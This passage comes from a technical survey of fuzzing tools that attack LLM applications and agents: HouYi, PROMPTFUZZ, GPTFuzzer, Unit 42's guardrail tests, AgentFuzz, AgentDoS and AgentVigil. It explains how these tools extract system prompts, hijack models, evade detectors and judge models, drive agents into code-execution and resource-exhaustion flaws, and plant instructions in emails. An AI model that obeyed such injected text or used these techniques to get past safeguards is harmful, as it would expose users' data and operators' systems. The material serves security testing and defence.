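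The researchers think the other five applications resisted attack because of how they were designed. Three used models built for one narrow task, one heavily processed the model's output before showing it, and one combined a language model with speech output.

Among the 31 cases, the researchers extracted the prompt from 13 applications. They built a copy of Writesonic from its leaked prompt, and the copy gave very similar answers. The other common result was that a user could get the application to do unrelated work at the developer's expense. The paper calculates that Parea could lose $259.20 a day if somebody used the service at full speed around the clock, but nobody recorded such a loss. The objection from the pilot also applies to the chatbots, since writing a short program on request may be part of their normal function. The vendors' ten confirmations are therefore better evidence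 than the count of 31.

The researchers also tested HouYi against six defences that rearrange or label the prompt or have another model screen it. They report that HouYi got past all of them but give no success rates. They expected some of their findings to become outdated as vendors changed their applications and models.

### PROMPTFUZZ and the Tensor Trust game

PROMPTFUZZ, also by GPTFuzzer's first author, Jiahao Yu, applied proper fuzzing to direct prompt injection. Its test data came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect their accounts with prompts and try to break into one another's. The defender writes text to go before and after the attacker's input. The attacker wins by getting the model to reveal a secret access code (extraction) or to print "Access Granted" (hijacking).

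Yu and colleagues split the fuzzing into two phases because many seeds don't produce successful attacks. In the prepare phase, the fuzzer applies each of five mutators to each of 80 human-written attacks and tests the results on 50 practice defences, using 20,000 queries per task. It then ranks the seeds and mutators by success, keeps the 50 best seeds and saves successful mutants as examples.

The focus phase uses the results from the first phase to attack 150 other defences. The fuzzer picks a seed by tree search, much as GPTFuzzer does, and prefers mutators that did well in the first phase. It shows the rewriting model three successful examples similar to the seed, then runs the new prompt against one defence after another. By default, it abandons a prompt that can no longer reach half the success count of the best one so far. If the best has beaten 90 of the 150 defences, the fuzzer abandons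 a new prompt after roughly 105 failures, because it can no longer reach 45 successes.

Against GPT-3.5, the best extraction prompt from PROMPTFUZZ beat 65% of the defences. An adapted GPTFuzzer with the same query budget reached 35%, and the best original attack 21%. For hijacking, the figures were 75%, 53% and 18% respectively. The whole campaign for one task took at most 150,000 queries and cost about $30. Removing either the ranking of seeds or the early stopping reduced the hijacking figure to about 41%, but reduced the extraction figure by only a few points.

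These rates somewhat overstate PROMPTFUZZ's performance, because the researchers scored it on the same 150 defences it had used to develop its prompts. The live game was a more independent test. In May 2024, the researchers spent two hours entering ten finished prompts by hand and reached seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts. They broke into four of the other accounts in the top ten but none of the top four. The ranking depends on the balance each player has stolen or kept, so it is only a rough measure of attacking skill. The seeds came from attacks that the game's players had written, so the success is due to both human ideas and automated refinement.

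The prompts also worked on finished products. The researchers adapted six of them to ask for the system prompt and tried them by hand on 20 popular applications, ten from the Coze store and ten from OpenAI's store for custom chatbots. With one of the six, 13 of the 20 applications returned text that the researchers counted as the system prompt.

The researchers then tried to fix GPT-3.5 by training it further (fine-tuning) on 1,940 examples that included injections and the correct responses to them. The best original attack now beat fewer than 5% of the defences in either task. But when they ran PROMPTFUZZ again on the improved model, its best prompt still beat over 10%, and its prompts together beat over 40%. Retesting with only the old attacks would have made the model look almost secure. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of the cost, so the exact figures are uncertain.

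The researchers also submitted successful prompts to two commercial injection detectors. The detectors missed at most 5% of the prompts that PROMPTFUZZ developed against the original model. Of those it developed against the fine-tuned model, they missed 90% and 40% of the extraction prompts, and 70% and 45% of the hijacking prompts. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, but the difference is large. The researchers suggest that the stronger model forced the fuzzer to find stealthier wording. If so, a company can't assess a detector and a model separately and add up their protection, because attacks that get past one may also be good at evading the other.

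### How the fuzzers judged success

These tools read text and decide from it whether an attack worked, and each way of deciding makes different mistakes.

PROMPTFUZZ uses string matching and counts an attack as successful if the output contains the access code or the words "Access Granted". This check is fast and deterministic. The access code is in effect a canary planted by the defender, and a model is very unlikely to guess an unusual one. The check for "Access Granted", used for hijacking attacks, is weaker because a refusal that quotes the phrase would also count as a success.

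String matching is much less useful when the tester has no exact string to look for. A tester can search for typical refusal phrases and count every other answer as a jailbreak, but models refuse in many ways, and some answer a harmful question and then add a warning. For GPTFuzzer, the researchers labelled 7,700 ChatGPT answers by hand and trained a classifier on 80% of them. They counted an answer with harmful content as a jailbreak even if it included a warning, and an answer in the requested role that left out the harmful content as a refusal. They then tested five methods of judging answers on the remaining 1,540, which came from questions the classifier had not seen.

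| Method | Correct overall | Jailbreaks caught | Refusals wrongly flagged | Time for all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT as judge | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 as judge | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| Trained classifier | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 s |

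The moderation service did badly partly because a harmful answer, such as a plan for a crime, may contain no offensive words. The trained classifier was the most accurate, but its test answers came from the same model and templates as its training answers, so it would probably be less accurate on a new target.

Even a small false positive rate makes reported successes unreliable when real ones are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 answers are real jailbreaks and that the classifier's error rates stay the same. It would catch 94 of the 100, but it would also flag about 268 of the 9,900 refusals. Only about a quarter of the reported successes would be real, or about a tenth with GPT-4 as the judge. Reported successes therefore become less reliable as the model under test gets safer. In GPTFuzzer, false successes also affect later queries, because a template with a false success joins the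 seed pool and the fuzzer uses more queries to test variants of it.

HouYi uses GPT-3.5 to judge the answers during the search, and people check the final results. A model can judge whether an attack met any goal the tester can describe, without labelled examples. Manual checking removes false successes, but it can't recover real ones that the model missed. Even people can struggle to verify a leaked prompt, since a model may invent a convincing one. Liu and colleagues asked vendors to confirm the prompts they had extracted. A tester who owns the application can compare the output with the real prompt.

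An attacker can also target the judge. One PROMPTFUZZ prompt both got past a commercial detector and hijacked the language model behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Discover Major Security Gaps in LLM Guardrails* reports that in March 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, manipulated judge models into approving policy violations. A fuzzer whose judge reads the same hostile text as its target can therefore record a failed attack as a success, or a successful one as a failure.

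### Newer models and Unit 42's 2026 study

GPTFuzzer became much less effective as models improved. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) tested it on 200 harmful requests, with a limit of 4,000 queries per model. GPTFuzzer got answers to all of them from GPT-3.5 Turbo but to only 28% from GPT-4o. The paper's own fuzzer, a successor to GPTFuzzer, reached 98% on GPT-4o. These results, which come from the successor's developers, suggest that GPT-4o was still vulnerable to fuzzing despite its resistance to GPTFuzzer.

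Other teams continued this work with *PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), which aims for jailbreaks that are harder to notice, and *Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click* (Shimony and Dvash, 2025), which presents a fuzzing tool from the security company CyberArk. Such tools are hard to rank by their published success rates because, according to Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *JailbreakRadar*, researchers have tested their attacks in isolation, with mismatched settings or few competing methods.

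In 2026, Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken* applied a simpler method to newer models. The group took questions about how to make four weapons and generated 100 variants of each by making small random edits that kept the key words. The method borrows from genetic algorithms, which improve candidates over many generations, but the researchers seem to have made most of the edits before sending the prompts to a model. In that respect, the method is closer to Miller's random characters than to AFL. The group tested three chat models and a content filter, which labels prompts as harmful or harmless. The study does not name the four systems, which were all released in 2024 or 2025.

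| Target | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat model | 5% | 16% | 8% | 90% |
| First open chat model | 1% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Second open chat model | 20% | 63% | 24% | 75% |
| Open content filter | 98% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

The figures are the share of the 100 variants that got through. A variant got through a chat model if the answer included information about the weapon's ingredients, and got through the filter if the filter labelled it harmless.

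A single test question can be misleading. A tester who tried only "bomb" on the closed model would have reported a 5% failure rate and missed the 90% rate for "torpedo". Whether a model was open or closed was also a poor guide to how well it did, since one open model did better than the closed one and the other did worse on three of the four words.

Crude edits also worked better than the failure of conventional fuzzers on multi-agent applications might suggest. Unit 42's edits could damage the grammar but kept the important words, and apparently a model can often still interpret a question that the guardrail (a filter, rule or trained refusal meant to stop harmful content) no longer detects.

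Some of the numbers need caution. The published results do not include the unedited questions, so they do not show how much the edits contributed. The filter might have missed some of the plain questions too. An answer about the ingredients of a torpedo may also contain only information found in an encyclopedia, and the closed model may have treated the question as one about engineering, but the oracle counts that answer as a failure just as it does detailed instructions for a bomb.

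Unit 42 began the work in 2024 and found similar evasion rates on a release about four versions earlier in the same model family, though it says this was not a controlled comparison. The tests also covered models through their APIs, without the access limits, output checks and other protections of a finished product. The results apply most directly to companies that run an open model with few added protections or rely on the filter as their main defence.

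Unit 42, whose parent company sells AI security products, recommends repeating such tests whenever the model, the prompt or the filter changes. The fine-tuning experiment with PROMPTFUZZ supports this and suggests that the fuzzer should search for new attacks each time, not just replay old ones. Unit 42 also expects companies to find it harder to keep an application within its purpose than to block obviously harmful requests. A translation tool that starts writing code breaks its developer's rules, but a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to stop it. HouYi exploited the same gap three years earlier.

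## Open-source agent servers: AgentFuzz and AgentDoS

Attacks on an agent server can do more damage than attacks on a chatbot, which mostly produce unwanted text. The server passes the model's output to ordinary functions that run code, query databases or download files. Open-source projects such as AutoGPT, Dify and LangFlow let anyone install an agent on a server and offer it over the web. Because their code is public, a tester can first find the dangerous functions and then direct the fuzzing towards them, which outsiders could not do with Copilot. AgentFuzz and AgentDoS, two fuzzers from overlapping teams at Fudan University in Shanghai, work this way. AgentFuzz mainly looks for prompts that make a server run an attacker's code or query, and AgentDoS looks for prompts that use up its memory or disk.

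### From a prompt to a line of code

In a taint-style vulnerability, a program passes data from a source to a sink without checking it properly. The name comes from a technique that marks outside data as "tainted" and tracks it through the program. SQL injection, which inspired HouYi, is one example. In an agent, the prompt is the source, and the data passes through the model before reaching the sink.

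Fengyu Liu, Yuan Zhang and colleagues, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, the paper on AgentFuzz, illustrate this with a flaw they found in a popular agent, whose developers have since patched it. The agent had three tools: a web search, a document search, and a document search that also checked permissions. The data flowed as follows:

1. The attacker sent a prompt to the agent's web interface. This was the source.
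2. The application passed the prompt to the model. The prompt asked for a document search with a permission check, so the model replied with the name of that tool and the text to search for.
3. The application looked up the tool by name and ran it on the text.
4. If the text contained a certain keyword, the tool split it at a colon and gave the second part to `eval`, a Python function that runs a string as code. This was the sink.

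An attacker who put code after the colon could therefore run it on the server. The model only had to choose the tool the user had asked for and copy the search text. The mistake was in the tool, which treated part of a search query as code. Programmers like `eval` because it turns text such as a sum or a list into a value, but it also runs any other Python expression.

### LLMSmith and the limits of reading the code

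Tong Liu, Zizhuang Deng and colleagues (2023) had already searched for such paths with a tool called LLMSmith, described in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider can run code on a server.) LLMSmith uses static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. It finds each call to a dangerous function such as `eval`, then traces back through the callers until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. This sequence of calls is known as a call chain.

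Python makes these chains hard to trace. In the document search, one line runs whichever tool the model's output names, so the connection between that line and the tool exists only while the program is running. Because of this indirect call, an analyser working backwards from `eval` finds the search tool but no line that calls it, and may miss the vulnerability.

If LLMSmith can't find a caller for a function that belongs to a class (a named bundle of data and functions), it looks for code that uses the class instead. This let it trace a chain through a LangChain tool that runs Python code. LangChain is a popular framework for building LLM-integrated applications. But LLMSmith matches calls to functions largely by name, and many tools have a function called `run`, so it can link code that never interacts and raise false alarms. Even a correct chain can be harmless if the data at the end is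 a fixed string that no user can change.

LLMSmith found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution, and the developers confirmed 11. Tong Liu and colleagues then tried prepared prompts on 51 applications, starting with simple probes and adding jailbreaks when those failed. They could run code on 16 applications and inject database commands into another. LLMSmith's live tests used a fixed set of prompts, whereas AgentFuzz evolves new ones from the results of earlier runs.

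### How AgentFuzz works

AgentFuzz is a directed greybox fuzzer, which means it tries to reach a chosen place in the code, whereas AFL keeps any input that reaches new code. This avoids part of the problem with code coverage in agents, because a tester can record whether a run reached a specific target, such as a call to `eval` inside one tool.

The fuzzer begins with static analysis, much as LLMSmith does. It locates every call to a function on a list of sinks and traces the callers backwards as far as it can. It uses the resulting call chain mainly as a description of the target, so the chain can be incomplete. Developers tend to give tools informative names, and the model relies on those names to decide which tool to call.

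A language model then reads the function and class names in the chain, works out what the tool is probably for and writes a seed, which is an ordinary request that should make the agent use the tool. For a chain that runs from a calculator to `eval`, the seed would be a request to calculate something.

AgentFuzz runs each seed on the agent, records which functions the agent called, and computes a score:

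*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*

*S* is a language model's score, from 0 to 10, for how closely the functions called in the run match the target in meaning. *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the shortest distance in the code from any function called in the run to the sink. If AgentFuzz can't find a path, *D* is 0. *P* is a penalty of 0.2 for each time the fuzzer has chosen this seed plus 0.1 for each time it has chosen any seed for the same call chain.

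Suppose seed A has *S* = 10 and reached the right tool but stopped two steps before the sink. Its score is 5 + 0.25 = 5.25. Seed B has *S* = 8 and led to a similar but wrong tool with no known path to the sink, so it scores 4. The fuzzer works on A first. If A's score doesn't improve, the penalties bring it below B's after seven rounds, and the fuzzer switches to B.

With these weights, the mark for meaning can add up to 5 points, while a distance of one step adds only 0.5. The fuzzer therefore relies mostly on the language model's mark. This is reasonable for a program full of indirect calls, where the distance is often unknown, but an error in this mark can easily outweigh the evidence from the code.

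The fuzzer has two mutators. The functionality mutator handles runs in which the agent chose the wrong tool. For example, if a request to find documents containing some word leads to the ordinary document search, the mutator compares the functions that ran with the target chain and rewrites the request to mention permission checks. For each seed, it keeps a history of earlier attempts and their scores so that the rewriting model can avoid repeating mistakes.

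AgentFuzz uses the argument mutator when the agent has chosen the right tool but a condition in the code stops the data from reaching the sink. In the document search, for example, the text has to contain the keyword. AgentFuzz runs the tool's code on actual values while recording a formula for how each variable depends on the tool's input, a technique known as concolic execution. It then uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to find an input from these formulas that would satisfy the condition.

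The fuzzer can't pass this input to the tool directly, because the model writes the tool's input. Instead, the fuzzer finds the longest string shared by the prompt and the tool's old input, and replaces that string in the prompt with the new value. This works because a model asked to search for a phrase usually copies it exactly. It would work less well for a tool whose input the model composes rather than copies from the prompt.

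Once a run reaches the sink, the fuzzer inserts a harmless payload, such as a command to print a number or a request to the server's own address. Hooks in the running program record what the sink receives, and the oracle reports a vulnerability if the payload arrives there as part of the code or command. AgentFuzz therefore doesn't need a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, which is an advantage over most chatbot fuzzers.

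### What AgentFuzz found

Fengyu Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. AgentFuzz reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them. The researchers checked every report by hand and found no false positives. By the time of publication, 23 of the vulnerabilities had CVE numbers (one passage in the paper gives 27, but its list contains 23).

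| Sink | What an attacker could do | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of text as Python code | Run code on the server | 13 |
| Request to a web address | Make the server contact systems an outsider can't reach | 10 |
| Operating-system command | Run commands on the server | 5 |
| Database query | Read or change stored data | 4 |
| Web-page template | Run code through the template language | 2 |

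A harmless payload proves only that an attacker's text can reach the sink. The agent's model might print a number on request but refuse to open a connection for an intruder. The researchers therefore replaced the harmless payloads with malicious ones and exploited all 34 flaws. In 14 cases they needed simple prompt injection to make the model comply, and in five they had to bypass restrictions on what the code could do. According to the paper's list, two flaws needed both, so half of the 34 needed neither.

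Fuzzing an application cost at most $6.90 in model fees at January 2025 prices. The time limit was five minutes per sink, and the full experiment took 69 hours of processor time, or about two hours per vulnerability found. A project could afford to run the test before every major release, but someone first has to add the recording code to each agent by hand.

On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith's static analysis found 10 of the vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms. The paper says that AgentFuzz is 33 times more precise, mostly because it runs the program. If AgentFuzz had reported all 828 calls to sinks that its static analysis located, its precision would have been about 4%, compared with 3% for LLMSmith. Testing the calls in the running agents raised it to 100%.

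LLMSmith missed 25 vulnerabilities, nine because of indirect calls and 16 because its list of sinks contained only three functions. Lengthening the list would have been easy, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of fuzzing for finding flaws, as opposed to confirming them.

The paper also reports a recall of 97% for AgentFuzz, which found 34 of 35 known vulnerabilities. This is probably too high. The one it missed turned up when the researchers checked a random sample of 83 of the 794 sinks that AgentFuzz had not reported, and the paper counts it as the only miss among all 794. Of the other sampled sinks, 78 handled data that a user could not control, and in four the developers had restricted the data strictly enough. One miss in 83 would mean nine or ten among all 794, which would put the recall nearer 80%, though an estimate based on a single miss is very uncertain.

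The missed flaw was in Devika, an agent that stored the attacker's text and passed it to the sink only in the next exchange. AgentFuzz can't find such a flaw because it tests one prompt at a time. It can also miss flaws that appear only when one tool's output feeds another.

### AgentDoS and three ways to run out of resources

A server can also fail because it does exactly what its users ask. In a denial-of-service (DoS) attack, the attacker makes a service unavailable to other people, for instance by filling its disk. Jiaqi Luo, Jiarun Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, presented AgentDoS at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, a year after AgentFuzz appeared there. They began by studying when agents release the memory and disk space they use, and found three patterns:

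- Short-lived resources last for one exchange. An attacker has to exhaust them with a single prompt, for example by having the agent load one huge file many times.
- Long-lived resources last until the chat session ends. The conversation history is typical, and an attacker can make it grow by continuing the same conversation.
- Full-lifecycle resources are never released. An attacker can build them up over any number of sessions.

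The paper's main example is an agent with a download tool. Its developers had limited the number of exchanges in a session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, which the researchers estimate would allow about 300 MB. Both limits worked as intended, but the agent never deleted the files, and neither limit accounted for those left by earlier sessions. An attacker could therefore fill the disk by repeatedly starting a new session and downloading another file. Filling a 10 GB disk, the researchers' default, would take 34 downloads of that size, or about 17 minutes.

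AgentDoS starts by searching the code for operations that write to disk, add items to a list or similar structure, or parse web pages, since a deeply nested page can use a lot of memory. It then classifies each resource by whether the code deletes the data after the exchange or at the end of the session. This classification was correct for 95.2% of a sample that the researchers checked by hand. AgentDoS discards operations that a user can't influence and those that already have a size limit. In the 20 agents tested, 2,025 operations remained.

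The fuzzing resembles AgentFuzz's, with a few important changes. The model that writes the seeds also sees the agent's system prompt, which AgentDoS captures by sending a greeting and recording what the application passes to its backend model. The score combines how close a prompt came to the target with how much memory or disk it used. For a short-lived resource, the second part is

*R* = 100 × (*m*<sub>peak</sub> − *m*<sub>start</sub>) / *m*<sub>total</sub>

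where the three quantities are the highest use during the run, the use before it, and the total available. On a server with 4 GB of memory, a prompt that pushes use up from 1 GB to 2 GB scores 25. For the other two patterns, AgentDoS replaces the peak with the amount still in use afterwards, because only what remains can accumulate.

One mutator, the explorer, rewrites a prompt until it reaches the target operation. A second, the exploiter, then tries to make the operation use more resources. Its prompts can link to files the researchers prepared, such as web pages of about 30 GB and pages nested about 15 million levels deep. AgentDoS sends prompts within one session or across several, depending on the pattern. The oracle reports a vulnerability if the agent stops responding during the target operation. This is close to the check Miller's group used in 1989.

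AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 agents. Fifteen of them have CVE numbers, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI. None of the four in LangFlow has one, so the number of CVE entries reflects how projects handle reports more than how secure they are.

The researchers again found no false positives, but their estimate of recall has the same problem as AgentFuzz's. They report 94.7%, based on two misses in a sample of 103 unreported operations. At that rate, there would be nearly 40 misses among all the unreported operations, and AgentDoS would have found only about half of the real vulnerabilities. Two misses are too few for a firm estimate, but a project may still have such flaws even if AgentDoS reports none.

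The severity also depends on the server's hardware. The researchers gave each agent the minimum hardware its documentation required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if the documentation gave no figure. A larger machine would survive longer, but if the agent never releases the resources it uses, the extra capacity only delays the failure. A quota on each user or session could prevent it.

### Which parts of the fuzzers did the work

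Both teams ran ablation studies, testing their tools with one part removed at a time. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities each version found.

| Version | AgentFuzz | AgentDoS |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34 | 36 |
| Ready-made seeds instead of seeds written for each target | 19 | 31 |
| Random choice of seeds | 26 | 25 |
| Choice of seeds by distance to the sink, ignoring meaning | 27 | not tested |
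| No mutation | 25 | 16 |

AgentFuzz found 25 of its 34 vulnerabilities without changing the wording of its first requests, so most of its success came from giving a language model the right function and having it write a sensible request. The mutators found the other nine. In AgentDoS, mutation accounted for more than half of the findings, probably because text only has to reach `eval` to cause harm, whereas a download tool can run many times harmlessly. AgentDoS has to keep increasing the load after it reaches the target, and it tracks its progress by measuring memory or disk use.

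Choosing seeds by distance score alone found one more vulnerability than choosing them at random, which could be chance. Distance guides directed fuzzers for conventional software, but in these agents most seeds that fail never reach any code with a known path to the sink, so they all get the same score of zero.

Luo and colleagues also ran AgentFuzz on the resource problems, after giving it AgentDoS's targets and oracle. It found three of the 38 known flaws. It missed five because it starts a new session for every prompt and so can't build up a long conversation, and the other 30 because it had no way to favour prompts that used more resources. AgentFuzz wasn't designed for this task, but the result shows that reaching the dangerous function and causing the harm can be separate search problems. The two tools also differ in price, with AgentDoS using about $44 in model fees per agent.

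### Does a sandbox make the flaws harmless?

Many people run agents in a sandbox, often a Docker container. One could object that code execution then hardly matters, because some agents run code for their users as a normal feature and an attacker who takes over a disposable container gains very little.

Fengyu Liu and colleagues reply that the container may hold things worth stealing or damaging. An agent needs a key to pay for its model calls, and an attacker who can read the key can run up charges on the owner's account. If the agent has access to a database, the attacker does too and can delete users' data. LLMSmith's tests on applications support this point. After breaking into an application, Tong Liu and colleagues could hijack its answers to other users without contacting them, and could steal the keys those users had entered.

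The AgentFuzz team also found that some developers ran the code-execution tool in its own container but left dangerous functions in other components, such as the parser that reads the model's output. An attacker who reaches a sink in the parser runs code in the main application, outside the container.

I find the second reply more convincing because it holds even if the sandbox is perfect. The first depends on what the operator puts inside the sandbox. A fresh container for each request, with no keys, database access or network connection, would make most code execution fairly harmless. The researchers recommend isolation where an agent has to run code, but warn that a container for every request can be expensive. Tong Liu and colleagues raised similar doubts in 2023, arguing that conventional sandboxes were too bulky for small applications and that strict ones could stop a framework from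 working properly.

The five flaws that required the researchers to get around code restrictions are limited evidence against sandboxes. The researchers' techniques, such as reloading Python functions that the developers had removed, defeat restrictions within the Python language but don't break out of a Docker container. But containers can also have gaps, as when the block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed in the ReLeak attacks.

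A container with resource limits protects the rest of the machine from resource exhaustion, but not the agent running inside it. Luo and colleagues ran all 20 agents in Docker with fixed limits on memory and disk, and the agents in which they found flaws still stopped responding.

### Why a better model does not repair the code

Some of the developers had tried to solve the problem by instructing the model. Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent, for example, included an instruction for its model to reject requests that might pose a security risk. AgentFuzz still found a code-injection flaw in TaskWeaver, and the researchers exploited it by adding prompt injection and bypassing the code restrictions.

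A more careful model would stop some of these attacks. The 14 flaws that required prompt injection would be harder to exploit with a model that resists it well, and all of the AgentFuzz tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But the researchers exploited the other 20 without prompt injection, and a model has even less reason to refuse the denial-of-service attacks, because a request to download a file and summarise it looks normal. An attacker can even fill most of the disk and wait for another user's innocent request to crash the agent, so that the logs show that request as the cause.

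The defect also remains in the code when the model refuses. The same agent may later run on a different model, and people who install an open-source agent often choose the model themselves. In one of the cases Luo and colleagues sampled, only the backend model's limit on conversation length prevented an attack, by ending the session before memory ran out. A model with a higher limit could make that flaw exploitable without any change to the agent's code.

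Repairs to the code are usually ordinary. A calculator can replace `eval` with a function that accepts only arithmetic. Bisheng, another of the agents, restricted one of its `eval` calls to certain numeric values, and AgentFuzz could not get past the restriction. AutoGPT responded to the download problem by limiting each file to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and by deleting the folder when the task ends. A developer can test such a repair without a model by calling the function directly with hostile input, as with Copilot's link filter.

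Researchers have found similar defects beyond these two sets of 20 agents. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in software that uses or supports language models, and tests how well automated tools can repair the code. It cites a 2025 advisory about vLLM, a program for running models on a server, whose code for parsing the model's tool calls allowed remote code execution. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) classifies security advisories on GitHub and links 44% to supply-chain risks, 20% to excessive agency and 18% to prompt injection. Of these advisories, 37% combine several weaknesses, such as a manipulated prompt, poor checks on the model's output and a function with too much power. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved, so these shares depend on how the researchers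 selected and labelled the entries. When an attack relies on several weaknesses, a developer can often stop it by fixing the output check or restricting the function, even if the model still follows the manipulated prompt.

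## Agents that read mail and web pages, tested from outside: AgentVigil and an in-browser fuzzer

AgentFuzz and AgentDoS need an agent's source code, which companies that sell mail and web assistants rarely publish. An outside tester has roughly the same access as an attacker. They can put text where the assistant may read it, such as an email, a calendar entry or a product review, and check afterwards whether the assistant followed the instructions in it. They can't see the prompt the application assembles or, usually, its tool calls. They also don't control the user's request, so the planted text has to work with whatever the user asks for.

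Each test therefore gives the fuzzer only a yes or no, so an email the assistant almost obeyed scores the same as one it ignored. GPTFuzzer also discarded near misses, but most prompts to a chatbot can succeed on at least a few questions. With an agent that takes ten steps to finish a task, successes can be so rare that the search becomes little better than random guessing.

Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) present a fuzzer for this situation in *AGENTVIGIL*. Earlier versions of the paper called it AgentFuzzer and AgentXploit. They assume that the attacker can use the agent as an ordinary customer would and practise on tasks like those of other users. For example, the attacker can send a malicious email to a test account, ask the agent to check the mail, and then look in another inbox to see whether the secret arrived. This assumption is realistic for a product that anyone can sign up for,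 but less so for a company's internal assistant.

### AgentDojo

Testing on a live service is slow and could harm real users, so the team ran most of its tests on a benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments filled with invented data, which the agent's tools read and change as they would in a real mailbox or bank account.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | Example of an injection task |
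|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team chat and web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

A user task is what the legitimate user asks for, and an injection task is what the attacker wants. AgentDojo pairs each user task with every injection task in the same environment, and each pair is one security test. Its 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks make 629 pairs.

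The attacker's text goes into marked places in the data, such as the body of an email that the agent must read to finish the user's task. After the run, a short hand-written program checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance by looking in the bank account for the transfer the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues used these checks instead of a language model judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

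AgentDojo's checks are reliable but strict. One travel task asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. No attack on GPT-4o achieved both, although the agent often did one of the two. A user would consider either a serious failure, but AgentDojo counts a run with only one as a failed attack, and a fuzzer relying on that result would discard the prompt.

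An agent can also pass because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but couldn't. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent the injection tasks as ordinary user requests. If the agent can't complete a task when its own user asks, its failure to complete that task during an attack is weak evidence that it is secure.

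The benchmark came with a simple handwritten attack, a message telling the agent to do another task before the user's. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of the pairs when it addressed the model and the user by their correct names. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate. Injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with success rates of up to 70%.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo, which now has over 900 pairs, to test 13 models from six providers.

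### How AgentVigil scores and selects prompts

AgentVigil tests each prompt on many pairs because a single test can only succeed or fail, while the share of successes across the pairs can rise gradually as the prompt improves.

The fuzzer starts with attack templates from earlier research, online sources and the researchers' own ideas. Some templates assign the model a role, some imitate the markers that separate parts of a prompt, and others disguise the instruction. They have blanks for the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the fuzzer can adapt one template to many pairs of task and goal. A small language model creates new templates by applying GPTFuzzer's five mutations, such as rephrasing a template or combining two.

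AgentVigil then scores the new template:

score = *s* / *n* + *C* × *b* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs tested, *s* is the number of successful attacks, and *b* is the number of those successes on pairs that no earlier template had successfully attacked. The constant *C* sets the weight given to these new successes.

Suppose the fuzzer tests two templates on 20 pairs each, with *C* set to 1. Template A succeeds on eight pairs, but earlier templates had already broken all eight, so it scores 8/20 = 0.40. Template B succeeds on six pairs, including four that no earlier template had broken, so it scores 6/20 + 4/20 = 0.50. AgentVigil ranks B higher because of those four new successes. An exact copy of B, tested next with the same results, would score 0.30, since none of its successes would be new.

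The bonus rewards breaking a new pair, much as AFL rewards reaching a new jump in the code. In this example, A would rank first if *C* were below 0.5. Wang and colleagues don't give the value they used, so another team could not reproduce their rankings exactly.

The scoring algorithm also runs each pair only once per template. If a template succeeds by luck, the fuzzer still awards the bonus and marks the pair as broken for the rest of the campaign.

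To choose the next seed, AgentVigil adds the UCB1 bonus for rarely tried seeds to this score. It keeps a family tree of the templates, and each test of a new template reduces the bonus of all its ancestors. This stops the fuzzer from spending the whole campaign on one successful family. The researchers call the method Monte Carlo tree search, but it is simpler than GPTFuzzer's version because it compares all the seeds directly instead of descending the tree from the root. It then picks the best seed, or the best two if it will combine them.

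### Most of the gain on AgentDojo came from the seeds

Wang and colleagues ran AgentVigil against an AgentDojo agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini. They used 142 pairs of user tasks and injection tasks (the attacker's goals) for fuzzing and set aside 173 for later tests. Halving the two kinds of task separately in each environment gives exactly these totals, so the two sets probably share no user tasks or injection tasks. The fuzzer created three templates in each of ten rounds.

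They repeated the experiment on VWA-adv, a benchmark for web agents that work from both images and text, with GPT-4o as the backend model. This time the fuzzer created ten templates per round. Some VWA-adv attacks mislead the agent about an object, such as its colour, and others get it to take a different action, such as adding an item to the shopping cart. The researchers used only attacks that plant text.

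| Share of fuzzing pairs or tasks broken | AgentDojo, o3-mini | VWA-adv, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's handwritten attacks | 38% | 36% |
| AgentVigil's starting templates | 63% | 54% |
| After ten rounds of fuzzing | 71% | 70% |
| The five best templates on their own | 71% | 60% |

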